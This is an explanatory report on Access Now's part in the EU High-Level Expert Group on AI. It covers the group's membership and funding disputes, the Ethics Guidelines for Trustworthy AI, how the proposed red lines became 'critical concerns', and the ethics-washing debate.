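# Access Now in the EU High-Level Expert Group on AI and the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

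## What was the expert group, and what was Access Now's place in it?

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) was an advisory body to the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union. The Commission set it up in June 2018 with 52 members from companies, universities, public bodies and civil society. Over the following year the group wrote two reports. The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Guidelines) came out on 8 April 2019, and the Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI (the Recommendations) on 26 June 2019.

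Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, held one of the group's seats. It runs the RightsCon conference and lobbies governments on technology and human rights. Fanny Hidvégi represented it. *European Human Rights Agenda for the Digital Age Recommendations on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published by Access Now, lists her as Europe Policy Manager. The organisation both supported and criticised the Guidelines, for reasons that go back to views it published during the drafting.

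### Ethics, law and Access Now's position in 2018

Ethics guidelines like the expert group's are voluntary, and no court will punish a company merely for ignoring some or all of them. Fundamental rights, which the EU sets out in its Charter of Fundamental Rights, are law. Suppose a firm sorts job applications with a program that marks women down. If the firm has signed up to guidelines on fair AI, a rejected applicant can complain that it didn't follow them. She can also take the firm to court, whether or not it signed up, because EU law forbids sex discrimination in hiring.

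Access Now published two reports on AI in November 2018, five months after the Commission named the group. In one of them, *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Andersen observed that ethics had so far dominated the debate about "good" and "bad" AI. She argued that human rights are better defined than ethical principles and come with institutions that can hold someone to account and provide a remedy. But she called the two "mutually reinforcing". In her example, the rights to privacy and non-discrimination help define what a company's principle against reinforcing social bias requires, and human rights law offers a remedy if the company breaks it.

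The other report, Access Now's *Mapping Regulatory Proposals for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2018), compared the AI strategies of the EU, the Council of Europe and several national governments. It scored how each strategy treated individual rights, from 1 (ignores the right) to 3 (has a concrete or hard-law proposal to protect it). The Commission's strategy got a 3 for privacy but a 1 for freedom of expression, fair trial and free elections. Access Now judged that the Commission's thinking on AI regulation tended "towards soft norms", which include the expert group's guidelines.

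The report was more cautious about what should replace them than Access Now's later campaigning might suggest. It rejected self-regulation by powerful companies and wanted governments to draw "red lines" for themselves by banning any government use of AI found to cause human rights harms. Yet it warned against "knee-jerk lawmaking", citing Germany's hate speech law and the EU's copyright reform, and did not want "iron-clad regulation across the board". It wanted each socially significant use of AI to be assessed individually, within a consolidated European approach. Access Now's shorter summary, *Mapping artificial intelligence strategies in Europe*, warned authorities more bluntly not to let ethics become a "smokescreen" for an unregulated industry.

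### The mandate and the voting rules

The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, from March 2018, set out the group's mandate. The group had to write two reports, one proposing ethics guidelines and one recommending future policy. It also had to steer the European AI Alliance, an online forum for anyone interested in AI. The guidelines were to cover fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work and democracy, and more broadly the effect of AI on the Charter of Fundamental Rights. A footnote to the timetable states that the reports "will not bind the Commission to any specific follow up".

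Members served two-year terms without pay. Some sat in a personal capacity and had to act independently and in the public interest. Organisations chose their own representatives, but the Commission could refuse them. The call provided for "up to 30" members, but VentureBeat reported that the Commission had picked 52 from 500 applicants by June, and listed Access Now among the civil society members.

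The European Commission's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* required the group to adopt its reports by consensus "as far as possible". If the group voted, a simple majority of the members decided. Members who voted against or abstained had the right to attach a document summarising their reasons. According to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a revised version of the rules followed only in August 2019. Both reports were out by then.

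With 52 members, a simple majority meant 27 votes. Civil society had about six, so it could neither pass a text nor block one. The rules gave a small minority some bargaining power, because the group preferred consensus and a member who held out could force a vote. A written dissent attached to a document about trustworthy AI would also have embarrassed the Commission. But companies could hold out too, and there were more of them. Only members who voted against a text or abstained could attach their reasons, so a member who joined a consensus gave up that right. The deliberations were confidential unless a majority and the Commission agreed to open them, so the rules barred a member who lost an argument from telling the public how it had gone. Several members described the debates to journalists anyway.

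### Did business have a majority?

Access Now has described the group as having "a majority of business representatives". Readers can check this against three published counts. In *No red lines*, which the watchdog AlgorithmWatch carried when the Guidelines appeared, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and 26 including lobbying associations. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also counted 26, but out of a larger total. Commissioner Thierry Breton gave the Commission's own figures for the group's final membership in a written answer (European Commission, 2022).

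| Count | Total | Business | Academics | Civil society | Public bodies | Business share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klöver and Fanta | 52 | 26 | not given | 10 (see below) | not given | 50% |
| EUobserver | 56 | 26 | 21 | 6 | 3 | 46% |
| European Commission | 50 | 23 | 17 | 6 | 4 | 46% |

The totals differ at least partly because the membership changed. The Commission filled vacancies from a reserve list, where possible with people of a similar profile, and EUobserver's 56 probably includes both the members who left and their replacements. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation, had left the group by October 2018, four months after the first meeting. Klöver and Fanta's count of ten "organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights" equals the Commission's six civil society members plus four public bodies, so it may well include public agencies.

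Business did not have a majority on any of these counts. The highest was 26 members, exactly half the group and one short of the 27 votes needed to pass a text. Access Now's phrase is therefore numerically wrong, though the complaint behind it has some merit. Twenty-six members voting together could have blocked any text, even if they could not have passed one alone. Business was also the largest bloc and outnumbered civil society by about four to one.

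Other members also objected to the mix. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that the group was "too industry-dominated". She pointed out that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by its own expert, by the trade association DigitalEurope and by the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. There was no academic specialist in data protection. Thiébault Weber represented the European Trade Union Confederation, which got in only after a member union gave up its place. He told EUobserver that six civil society members was "very, very low" and that nobody knew the selection criteria. The call had listed criteria, including relevant expertise and good English, but they were broad enough to justify almost any mix.

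The European Commission defended the group's membership by saying that its job was wider than ethics. It said the two reports needed people who knew research, deployment, business, law and data protection, and that the group had to include enough companies to cover different sizes and sectors. A spokesperson also pointed to the members' "diverse views" and to the balance of gender and geography. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope and a member of the group, called it "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group". When the work ended, she also argued in DigitalEurope's *High-Level Expert Group points to lack of skills, data and infrastructure* (2020) that good policy depends on involving the key actors early.

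This argument has some force for the Recommendations, since half of that report's title is about investment. It is weaker for the Guidelines, since Klöver and Fanta counted only four experts in ethics among the 52. It also has to be weighed against EUobserver's finding, from internal documents, that the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. If that is right, the Commission had thought a different balance workable but moved away from it while the group grew well past the 30 seats in the call.

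Industry's seats did not win it every argument, though it did prevail in the much larger one over the red lines. Members told EUobserver that Google's representative, Jakob Uszkoreit, proposed copying part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the group's text, and that others refused. They also fought over whether to draft in Google Docs. EUobserver reports that the group chose a different system, but the European Commission's slides for the October 2018 meeting in Helsinki, *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), describe something closer to a compromise, in which the Commission's own platform was mandatory and Google Docs was "optional".

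### Money from technology companies

EUobserver found that at least nine of the group's academics and civil society representatives came from institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Luciano Floridi's Digital Ethics Lab at Oxford took money from Google and Microsoft. Throughout his time in the group, Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both men denied any conflict of interest, and Renda said that Google had no part in choosing him for the post and never interfered in his work. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, told EUobserver that such money can matter without changing anyone's mind, because academics who are critical of the industry are less likely to apply for the posts it funds, which he called "self-selection".

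Access Now also took money from technology companies. Daniel Leufer, its Europe Policy Analyst, replied that the organisation had criticised the industry's dominance in the group and pushed for regulation and red lines. He told EUobserver that Access Now was "massively critical" when it had cause to be, but that it did not lobby against technology as such and worked with companies to improve their practices.

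Access Now had one such tie itself, disclosed on the cover pages of its own publications. The Vodafone Institute, the telecoms company's think tank, supported the 2018 mapping report and was a partner in the follow-up published two years later. The first report still attacked corporate self-regulation, which counts in Leufer's favour. But the tie means that industry and its critics in the group were less clearly separated than the seat counts suggest. Anyone who counts Floridi's or Renda's seat as an industry seat because of funding would have to explain why Access Now's should not be counted the same way.

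Only members who sat on the group in a personal capacity had to declare their interests; organisations had to join the EU's Transparency Register instead. The European Commission said it had scrutinised the declarations, but it refused to release them to EUobserver, saying they contained personal data.

### Hidvégi's part in the work

Hidvégi missed the group's first meeting, held in Brussels on 27 June 2018. The European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) list 44 members as present and her among the eight who sent apologies. One absence means little, and Floridi and the legal scholar Karen Yeung were away too. Under the rules, she could have lost her seat if she had missed a second meeting in a row, but she kept it.

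Hidvégi's absence matters for reading those minutes because they leave most speakers in the discussion unnamed. Someone at the meeting said that an ethical framework needed a legal framework alongside it to protect consumers, and the Commission agreed that implementation would have to cover legal protections. That was close to Access Now's own view, but the speaker cannot have been Hidvégi.

By October the group had split the work into twelve subgroups, four for the Guidelines and eight for the Recommendations, each with two rapporteurs to lead the drafting. The European Commission's slides list the rapporteurs by first name, and the first name of Access Now's representative, Fanny Hidvégi, is not among them. Pachl, also from civil society, was a rapporteur for the subgroup on regulation, alongside Bonefeld-Dahl, her main opponent on the subject. In the slides, the Commission also complained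 of "low interest" from contributors in the subgroups on the public sector and citizen engagement.

Hidvégi would still have had drafting to do, because the Commission told every member at the 8 November meeting to join the core writing team of two subgroups, according to a second set of slides, also titled *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018). Neither the June minutes nor the autumn slides show which two she joined, what she wrote or argued there, or how she would have voted.

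## What do the Guidelines say, and why did Access Now both support and criticise them?

The Guidelines are a voluntary framework for organisations that develop, deploy or use AI. Their central concept is Trustworthy AI, which has three components. It is lawful, complying with all applicable laws and regulations; ethical, respecting ethical principles and values; and robust, both technically and in its social setting, because even a well-meant system can cause accidental harm.

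The group wrote the Guidelines in three chapters, each more concrete than the one before. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group at the European Commission, later explained in her own name that it did this to avoid writing yet another list of principles that companies could adopt for the publicity (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*).

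The first chapter derives four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) from the rights in the EU Charter and international human rights law. Explicability means roughly that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a decision. The second chapter turns the principles into seven requirements. The table condenses the summary in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

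| Requirement | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions, and humans oversee the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, accuracy, reliable results and a fallback plan |
| Privacy and data governance | Data protection, good-quality data and legitimate access to it |
| Transparency | Traceable and explained decisions; people know that they are dealing with AI |
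| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias; access for everyone, whatever their disability |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Care for society, the environment and future generations |
| Accountability | Responsibility for outcomes, audits and accessible redress |

The third chapter is an assessment list, a set of questions under each requirement. The group had doubts about releasing it. According to Smuha, the group had planned to test the list on a few real uses of AI first, but nine months was too short. It proposed a pilot instead, which ran from June to December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The group presented the revised list, ALTAI, on 17 July 2020.

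### One system, from principle to question

Suppose a city welfare office buys software that ranks claimants by how likely their claims are to contain errors, so that inspectors know whom to visit first. The claimants have a fundamental right not to suffer discrimination. In the Guidelines, that right supports the principle of fairness, which leads to the requirement of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Under that requirement, the office should avoid unfair bias.

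ALTAI turns this into questions. An organisation should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it starts on the list, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Fundamental Rights* suggests some questions for that assessment. One is whether the system might discriminate against people on grounds that include social origin, property and disability. Two follow-up questions are whether the organisation has processes to test for such bias and to correct it.

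Suppose the software learned from past inspections, in which inspectors had mostly visited disabled people in poor districts, and it now puts similar people at the top of the ranking. An honest office would answer that the system may well discriminate and that the office has no process for detecting or correcting this.

According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI*, the results and any recommendations are confidential and only the user can see them. The office doesn't have to tell a regulator or the claimants, and it can go on using the software. It could also have skipped the question, because organisations may pick the elements of the list that they consider relevant. The accountability requirement includes redress for people the system harms, but the office would have to set that up itself, and the list wouldn't change a claimant's legal rights.

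The expert group designed ALTAI for self-evaluation, so it has no penalties. An office that wants to treat claimants fairly would learn from it what to check, and confidentiality probably makes honest answers more likely. But ALTAI gives an office that doesn't care about bias no reason to change anything.

### What the consultation changed

The December draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), had a different structure. It divided Trustworthy AI into two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness. Ethical purpose combined fundamental rights, existing regulation and "core principles and values". The draft listed five principles and ten requirements. The group took the principles from AI4People, a project whose lead author, Luciano Floridi, was also a member of the group. AI4People had borrowed four of them from medical ethics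 and added explicability.

The public consultation ran for six weeks and drew more than 500 comments. Many commenters objected that the draft confused ethics with law. According to Smuha, they worried that this would at best puzzle readers and at worst suggest that ethics could replace regulation. The objection had some grounds, since the group described ethics as "the foundation for" fundamental rights on one page and called fundamental rights "the bedrock" for ethical principles on the next. The group had also stated that following the Guidelines would not replace compliance with the law, but readers could easily miss this when a single component covered both ethics and law.

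The group set up a small "legal task force" to remove the confusion from the text. The revised version split the original first component into two, lawful and ethical. It also distinguished between fundamental rights as moral claims that all people have and as law that courts enforce, and put more stress on the Guidelines' non-binding status. Smuha did not name the task force's members, so this evidence does not show whether Hidvégi contributed to its work.

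Commenters also wanted to know what to do when two principles conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs. There it wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and no one may balance them against other goals, and that a system "should not proceed in that form" if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. The group also dropped the draft's aim of AI "made in Europe" because commenters thought the framework should apply to any AI used there.

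Commenters disagreed on other subjects. Some found the draft too negative about AI and others too optimistic. They were also split over whether to mention artificial general intelligence, a machine that could learn any intellectual task a human can. The members argued about that until the last hour of their last meeting. They also disagreed over beneficence, the principle that AI should do good, which was in the draft but is not among the final four principles. Smuha noted that the divisions on such questions often did not follow the lines between industry, academia and civil society.

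### Access Now's verdict in April 2019

All the members, including Hidvégi, signed the Guidelines, and none used the right to attach a dissenting opinion. They agreed to the document as a whole, and a notice on its first page states that not every member necessarily agrees with every statement in it. Access Now was therefore able to sign the text and also criticise it in public.

On 8 April 2019, the day the Guidelines came out, Access Now published a joint statement with BEUC and with ANEC, which represents consumers in technical standard-setting. In *AI ethics guidance a first step* (2019), the three organisations supported the Guidelines but stressed that they could only be a beginning. Hidvégi said that Trustworthy AI could be "a step in the right direction", but only if adequate safeguards followed and were enforced. BEUC's Ursula Pachl was blunter, saying that "Ethics are not enforceable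 protections" and calling for mandatory rules now.

Hidvégi and her colleague Daniel Leufer gave fuller reasons in an Access Now blog post, *Laying down the law on AI*. They first praised the expert group for starting from fundamental rights. They argued that this eased two difficulties facing any ethics guidelines: people disagree about ethics, and guidelines are voluntary. Rights gave the principles an agreed basis, and lawmakers should find it easier to turn principles drawn from the Charter into regulation later. This seems right, since a requirement not to discriminate, unlike a duty to "do good", already has a counterpart in law, with definitions and court rulings to build on.

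Apart from the imbalance in the group's membership, Hidvégi and Leufer had three main objections. The most serious was that the Guidelines "entirely omit the legal component" of Trustworthy AI. The welfare office would learn that its software must be lawful, but not which laws apply or what they require. "Entirely" is a little strong, since the requirements on privacy and discrimination overlap with existing law. In the group's defence, the Commission had asked for ethics guidelines, and a full guide to the law on AI would have been a large job. Still, the group had made lawfulness one of three necessary components, and it gave practitioners far less help with it than with the other two.

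Their second objection concerned advertising, the business model behind most of the big technology companies. Companies often blame the misuse of their algorithms on "hacks" or "bugs", but Hidvégi and Leufer replied that the features that make the algorithms profitable also encourage misuse. For example, a video site might recommend enraging clips because angry people watch for longer and see more advertisements. Its algorithm could be secure, accurate and reliable, and so pass every technical test of robustness. The Guidelines call for transparent business models, but a company can disclose a harmful business model and still keep it.

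Access Now also disliked the group's description of the assessment list as an occasion for open ethical reflection and not a set of boxes to tick. It answered that such reflection is useful, but that developers must first have "ticked all the boxes for legal and human rights compliance". *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI) later partly addressed this criticism. It places the rights assessment before the rest of the list and names a "clear distinction between legal obligations and recommendations" among its revisions. However, the expert group attributed the changes to feedback from the pilot and did not mention Access Now. The assessment also remained voluntary.

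The post ended with four requests to the Commission:

- map the laws that already apply to AI, and identify gaps and uncertainties
- update those laws where necessary, particularly on safety, liability, consumer protection and data protection
- review how well public bodies and companies are made to respect human rights when they use AI, and improve enforcement
- develop human rights and algorithmic impact assessments that someone can enforce

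The joint statement had much the same list, but asked for new consumer rights instead of impact assessments. Access Now also wanted the Commission to help civil society organisations take part in the pilot, possibly with funding, and to explain how anyone could "endorse, and enforce" Trustworthy AI. It still had to ask this even though it was a member of the group and the December draft had promised a mechanism for organisations to sign up to the Guidelines formally.

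### Do rights bind where ethics does not?

These objections rested on a general argument. Hidvégi and Leufer wrote that a company can perhaps write off a breach of an ethical principle as "collateral damage", but human rights "command respect and adherence in all circumstances". A month later, they and Lucie Krahulcova developed the argument in Access Now's response to the Australian government's draft ethics framework for AI.

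The first of the eight Australian principles was that an AI system must generate benefits for people that are greater than the costs. Access Now (2019) objected that nobody had explained how to compare the two. It asked whether large corporate profits could outweigh a loss of privacy for everyone, and whether harm would be permissible if it fell only on welfare recipients and saved money for others. It cited "robo-debt", Australia's automated recovery of supposed welfare debts, as a warning. It argued that human rights start from the idea that some harms are never permissible, whatever the benefit.

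Suppose the invented welfare office's software saves €2 million a year but wrongly costs 300 claimants €2,000 each. The harm comes to €600,000, so the system easily passes a test of net benefit. But if most of the 300 are disabled, a court would ask why the office treats disabled claimants worse, and the saving alone would not justify that treatment.

The contrast is less sharp for other rights. Access Now conceded that rights can conflict and that trade-offs are sometimes necessary, though it regarded them as exceptions. Governments may limit many rights, including privacy, if the limit is lawful and proportionate. A judge who decides whether a limit is proportionate also has to consider its benefits. But under human rights law the government has to justify the harm, and an independent court can reject its reasons, which is an advantage over a calculation that the office makes for itself.

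Human rights offer stronger protection than ethics codes only if a court has the power to enforce them, and Access Now's own account of Australia weakens its general claim that they do. Australia had signed seven core human rights treaties but had no national human rights charter and no affirmative right to privacy. Its Human Rights Commission could hear discrimination complaints but otherwise relied mainly on publicly criticising the government. An Australian whose privacy suffered might therefore get little more from human rights than from an ethics code. Even in the EU, the Charter applies mainly to EU institutions and to governments carrying out EU law, so it usually reaches companies through particular laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation. Rights bind where lawmakers have made them enforceable, which supports Access Now's demand for legislation but also means that appealing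 to human rights cannot replace it.

Smuha defended the group's approach, arguing that law and ethics are "both necessary, and neither sufficient". She thought it misplaced to blame the group for writing non-binding guidelines, because the Commission had asked for them and expert groups cannot make law. In her view, critics who did so were themselves confusing ethics with law. She added that many EU laws already applied to AI, that the Commission was speeding up its review of several of them, and that it had never announced a pause in new regulation. The group's second report, the Recommendations, would also deal with binding rules.

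This is a good answer to anyone who faulted the group for not passing laws, but it answers Access Now less well, because Access Now addressed its requests to the Commission and accepted that ethics had a role. Access Now and the Guidelines differed more over what to do when the law has not caught up with a technology. In the Guidelines, ethics helps to fill the gap. Access Now wanted human rights to fill it and lawmakers then to close it. A well-meaning welfare office can use ethical guidance at once, while a new law takes years. But claimants most need protection from an office that ignores such guidance, and for them Access Now's approach is better.

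### Had the Guidelines drawn any lines?

In its advice to Australia, Access Now presented the Guidelines as a model and praised them for stating clearly that AI must comply with the law before anyone turns to ethics. A month earlier, it had complained that they left out the legal component. The two statements are compatible because the Guidelines put legal compliance first but do not explain what it involves.

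Access Now also told the Australians that the Guidelines begin by "explicitly stating the lines that cannot be crossed". This is harder to reconcile with its April post, where it urged the Commission to recognise the need "to lay down what Europe's red lines are".

The text that Access Now quoted to the Australians states that AI systems should not "unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans". It contains no red line, meaning a use of AI that is ruled out altogether, because this sentence names no particular use and the word "unjustifiably" allows manipulation that someone considers justified. The section on trade-offs comes closer to a red line because it tells developers not to proceed in some cases, but the developers decide which cases those are.

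Access Now was probably comparing the Guidelines, which began with rights, to the Australian framework, which began with net benefits. By that comparison, the Guidelines did look firm. Access Now had not given up on red lines, since the same submission called for further legal steps to identify where governments should not permit AI at all. It also repeated the April post's warning that without binding rules Trustworthy AI could become an "empty brand name". But the submission to Australia still praised lines that, by Access Now's own account in April, Europe had not yet drawn.

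## How were the red lines dropped, and was it ethics washing?

The expert group had planned to draw red lines itself. The European Commission's slides for the October 2018 meeting in Helsinki divide the Guidelines into four parts: core values, implementation, a checklist and "Red Lines". The rapporteurs for the red lines were Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando. Six months later the group published the Guidelines without any red lines.

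### From "red lines" to "critical concerns"

The red lines may have been a fairly late addition to the plan. According to the European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018), the group's vice-chairs presented a structure for the Guidelines that centred on ethical intent and its implementation. Some experts at the workshop believed that AI needed no new regulation. Participants also noted that facial recognition can reunite families in an emergency but can also help a government suppress dissent. Since the same technology can serve both purposes, a red line would usually have to forbid a particular use.

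The Red Lines subgroup had 80 minutes in Helsinki on 8 October and three hours in Brussels on 8 November, according to the European Commission's agenda. Its next text was due on 16 November. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Bergmann also held several workshops. Their list of things nobody should do with AI in Europe included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automatic identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

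All four of Metzinger and Bergmann's subjects appear in the December draft, together with a fifth, long-term risks. But the High-Level Expert Group on AI put them under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". In the Guidelines, a critical concern is a use of AI that may conflict with the document's values but is not forbidden. The prohibition was therefore dropped between early November and 18 December. The group admitted in the draft that it "did not reach agreement" on how far these areas raise concerns, and it asked the public for advice. It called the passage on long-term risks "highly controversial".

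The draft did contain one red line, though it was not labelled as one. In a passage on citizens' rights, several pages before the critical concerns, the group wrote that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", which ruled out a specific use without exception. This conflicted with the later section on scoring, which objected to mass scoring "especially" when it was disproportionate or had no legitimate purpose, and so left room for some mass scoring. The group resolved the inconsistency by dropping the absolute sentence from the April text.

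### The December and April texts compared

In the December draft, the five critical concerns came at the end of the first chapter, directly after the ethical principles. In April the group rewrote all five and moved them to the end of the Guidelines, where they became examples alongside a list of AI's opportunities. A developer working through the document in order would reach them only after completing the assessment list.

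| Subject | December 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification | Presumes that people have not consented, unless existing law or the protection of core values clearly warrants the use | No presumption; existing law must clearly warrant the use, and any consent must be meaningful and verified |
| Covert AI | People always have to know whether they are dealing with a machine; warns of manipulation on an unprecedented scale | People should always know; the warning is gone |
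| Citizen scoring | Large-scale moral scoring by public authorities endangers freedom and autonomy | Covers private actors too; all scoring needs a clear justification, and people who cannot opt out need a way to challenge their scores |
| Autonomous weapons | Humans must remain responsible for all casualties; such weapons could also reduce collateral damage | Both statements are gone; support for the European Parliament's call for a binding position remains |
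| Long-term risks | Names artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving general AI | Calls for regular assessment; examples appear only in a footnote, which adds that many consider them unrealistic |

The group weakened the text in one way and strengthened it in another. If a shopping centre installed cameras that recognise visitors' faces, and no law clearly covered them, the December draft would have required the centre to assume that its visitors had not agreed. The April text drops that assumption, which removes a simple protection for people who never noticed the cameras. But it also requires a clear basis in existing law, whereas the December draft accepted "the protection of core values" as an alternative. A centre that followed the April text would therefore have to switch the cameras off.

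The group broadened the passage on scoring to cover companies as well as governments that rated people's general "moral personality". It also removed two sentences on weapons, one that critics of the technology would have liked and one that its defenders would have. Klöver and Fanta reported that the section on long-term risks had "disappeared completely", but a small part of it remained.

The April text does not declare any named use off limits. In slides from March 2019 on the European Parliament's website, Metzinger wrote that there were no non-negotiable red lines any more. Directly below that, he wrote that there "CAN be situations" in which no ethically acceptable trade-off is available. He was referring to the clause on trade-offs that tells developers not to proceed in such cases, which was the nearest thing to a prohibition that he could point to.

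### Who removed the term?

Metzinger blamed industry. He told EUobserver that the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, had instructed him after several meetings to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses of AI. By his account, industry representatives also threatened to leave the group unless the term was removed.

Ursula Pachl of BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DigitalEurope had made sure the term "red lines" was removed, and that industry members generally had been keen to play down AI's risks. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta, and did not reply to EUobserver three years later.

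The two accounts are compatible, since Bonefeld-Dahl could have been one of several industry members who insisted. Both are also consistent with the published texts, which show that the red lines disappeared but not who was responsible. However, both accounts come from members who lost the argument, and nobody from industry has publicly given their own. According to the October and November timetables, Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were scheduled to lead the subgroup on regulation while the Red Lines subgroup met, so Pachl probably learned what happened from plenary meetings or comments on drafts. Her account could still be right, because the whole group had to agree on the text in December.

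Besides the industry members who threatened to walk out, two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, said they would withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in, according to Klöver and Fanta. Metzinger, who had argued for including them, lost that dispute as well. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) wrote that he had helped Metzinger prepare some passages towards the end of the work, without success, and that he shared Metzinger's disappointment with the result.

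Smuha argued that the need for consensus meant that no group of stakeholders could impose its views on the others. This was true of adding text, which any determined minority could resist, but deleting text was easier. When a member threatens to leave over a passage, the easiest way to keep the consensus is to cut it, and the group seems to have done this for industry over red lines and for two academics over artificial consciousness. Supporters of the red lines could have made the same threat, but they would have risked losing a document that they mostly wanted to exist.

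### The charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing means using ethical debate or voluntary principles to delay, replace or avoid binding regulation. The usual source for the idea is *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), an essay by Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business. Wagner argued that companies and governments often treat ethics as an easy alternative to regulation, and that this could both limit fundamental rights and devalue ethics.

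DataEthics' *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation* quotes his example. At a conference in 2018, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, which she blamed on the British government. The talk of DeepMind's ethics drew attention away from the legal problem without anyone having to deny it.

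Metzinger's slides for the European Parliament similarly define ethics washing as "organizing and cultivating ethical debates" to delay, avoid or replace regulation, among other things. He applied the term to several targets, including Facebook, which had given the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for an institute of AI ethics, and governments, which he thought sometimes staged their own ethical debates instead of making rules.

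Metzinger applied the term "ethics washing" to the Guidelines in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an April 2019 article for the newspaper Tagesspiegel, where he called them a compromise of which he was "not proud". In extracts republished under the same title by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he described the Guidelines as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", and the whole story of Trustworthy AI as public decoration for an investment strategy. The scholarly paper *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) presents his account as a "particularly striking" example of ethics washing in action.

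But in the same article Metzinger called the Guidelines the best text in the world on the subject, and he told the Parliament that they were an "excellent first step". He could criticise the Guidelines and still rank them first because he thought the competition was poor, with nothing comparable in the United States or China. His contempt for the marketing of Trustworthy AI is harder to reconcile with a later interview in Forschung & Lehre (2021), in which he called Europe's basic idea exactly right and suggested that ethically trustworthy technology could be its selling point against American and Chinese rivals.

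Metzinger also had an interest in the matter, which he did not hide. He represented the European University Association in the group, and he proposed moving the debate from industry to the universities and spending an eighth of the EU's AI investment on an ethics hub and a network across them. He was therefore not a neutral witness, though that does not make his description of the drafting false.

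### How good are the replies?

Smuha treated the charge as a misreading of the Guidelines. Three of her points bear on the red lines.

She pointed out that the Commission had asked for a non-binding text, but that does not answer the complaint about the red lines, because a voluntary code can still list things its users should never do. The Commission's own slides from October had a place for red lines in the Guidelines, so the mandate evidently allowed them.

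Her observation that disputes often cut across stakeholder groups was about artificial general intelligence and beneficence, not the red lines. In the public accounts, industry was on one side of the dispute over the red lines, although Bergmann, who helped write the list, worked for a company.

Her last point, that there were no dissenting opinions, is good evidence that all the members preferred accepting the Guidelines to openly refusing them, but poor evidence against ethics washing, since Metzinger also signed and made his accusation within weeks.

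Whether this was ethics washing depends partly on whether the term refers to intent or effect. Metzinger and Smuha both define it by intent, as using ethics to avoid legal regulation. There is little evidence of that intent. The evidence suggests that industry members did not want prohibitions in the text, but a company might oppose them for other reasons, such as a belief that bans should be left to parliaments. Proving intent would require knowing what the companies hoped to gain from the Guidelines, and no member of the group has produced a document or statement from the companies on that.

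Christoph Lütge, the head of the institute in Munich, defended Facebook's gift in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), saying that "what counts for ethics is the outcome", even where a company's motives are doubtful. His test can also count against the Guidelines, because ethics can delay regulation even if nobody planned it.

According to Klöver and Fanta, the expert group broke off its discussion of legislation in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the Guidelines on time. They observed that the pause suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. The delay was probably short, since the Recommendations came out only a month after the May 2019 date in the Commission's October timetable. The pause may have done more harm by leaving less time to argue about regulation.

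The Guidelines did not replace the law in the long run, since lawmakers later built on them. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes them as the "backbone" of the AI Act's approach to trustworthiness. Lawmakers might have acted sooner or more strictly without the Guidelines, but there is no way to test that. Metzinger remained dissatisfied with the Commission after the group's two reports came out. In 2020 he and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, wrote about the Commission's White Paper on AI, which had disappointed many in the group, in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. According to the article's introduction, the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

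On this evidence, the claim that the Guidelines were meant to prevent regulation is unproven, and the claim that they did prevent it is mostly wrong. It is fair, though, to complain that the group set out to name uses of AI that Europe should not accept, failed to agree on them, and published a document whose confident tone gives readers little idea of that failure. The December draft had acknowledged the disagreement.

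### What Access Now's signature shows

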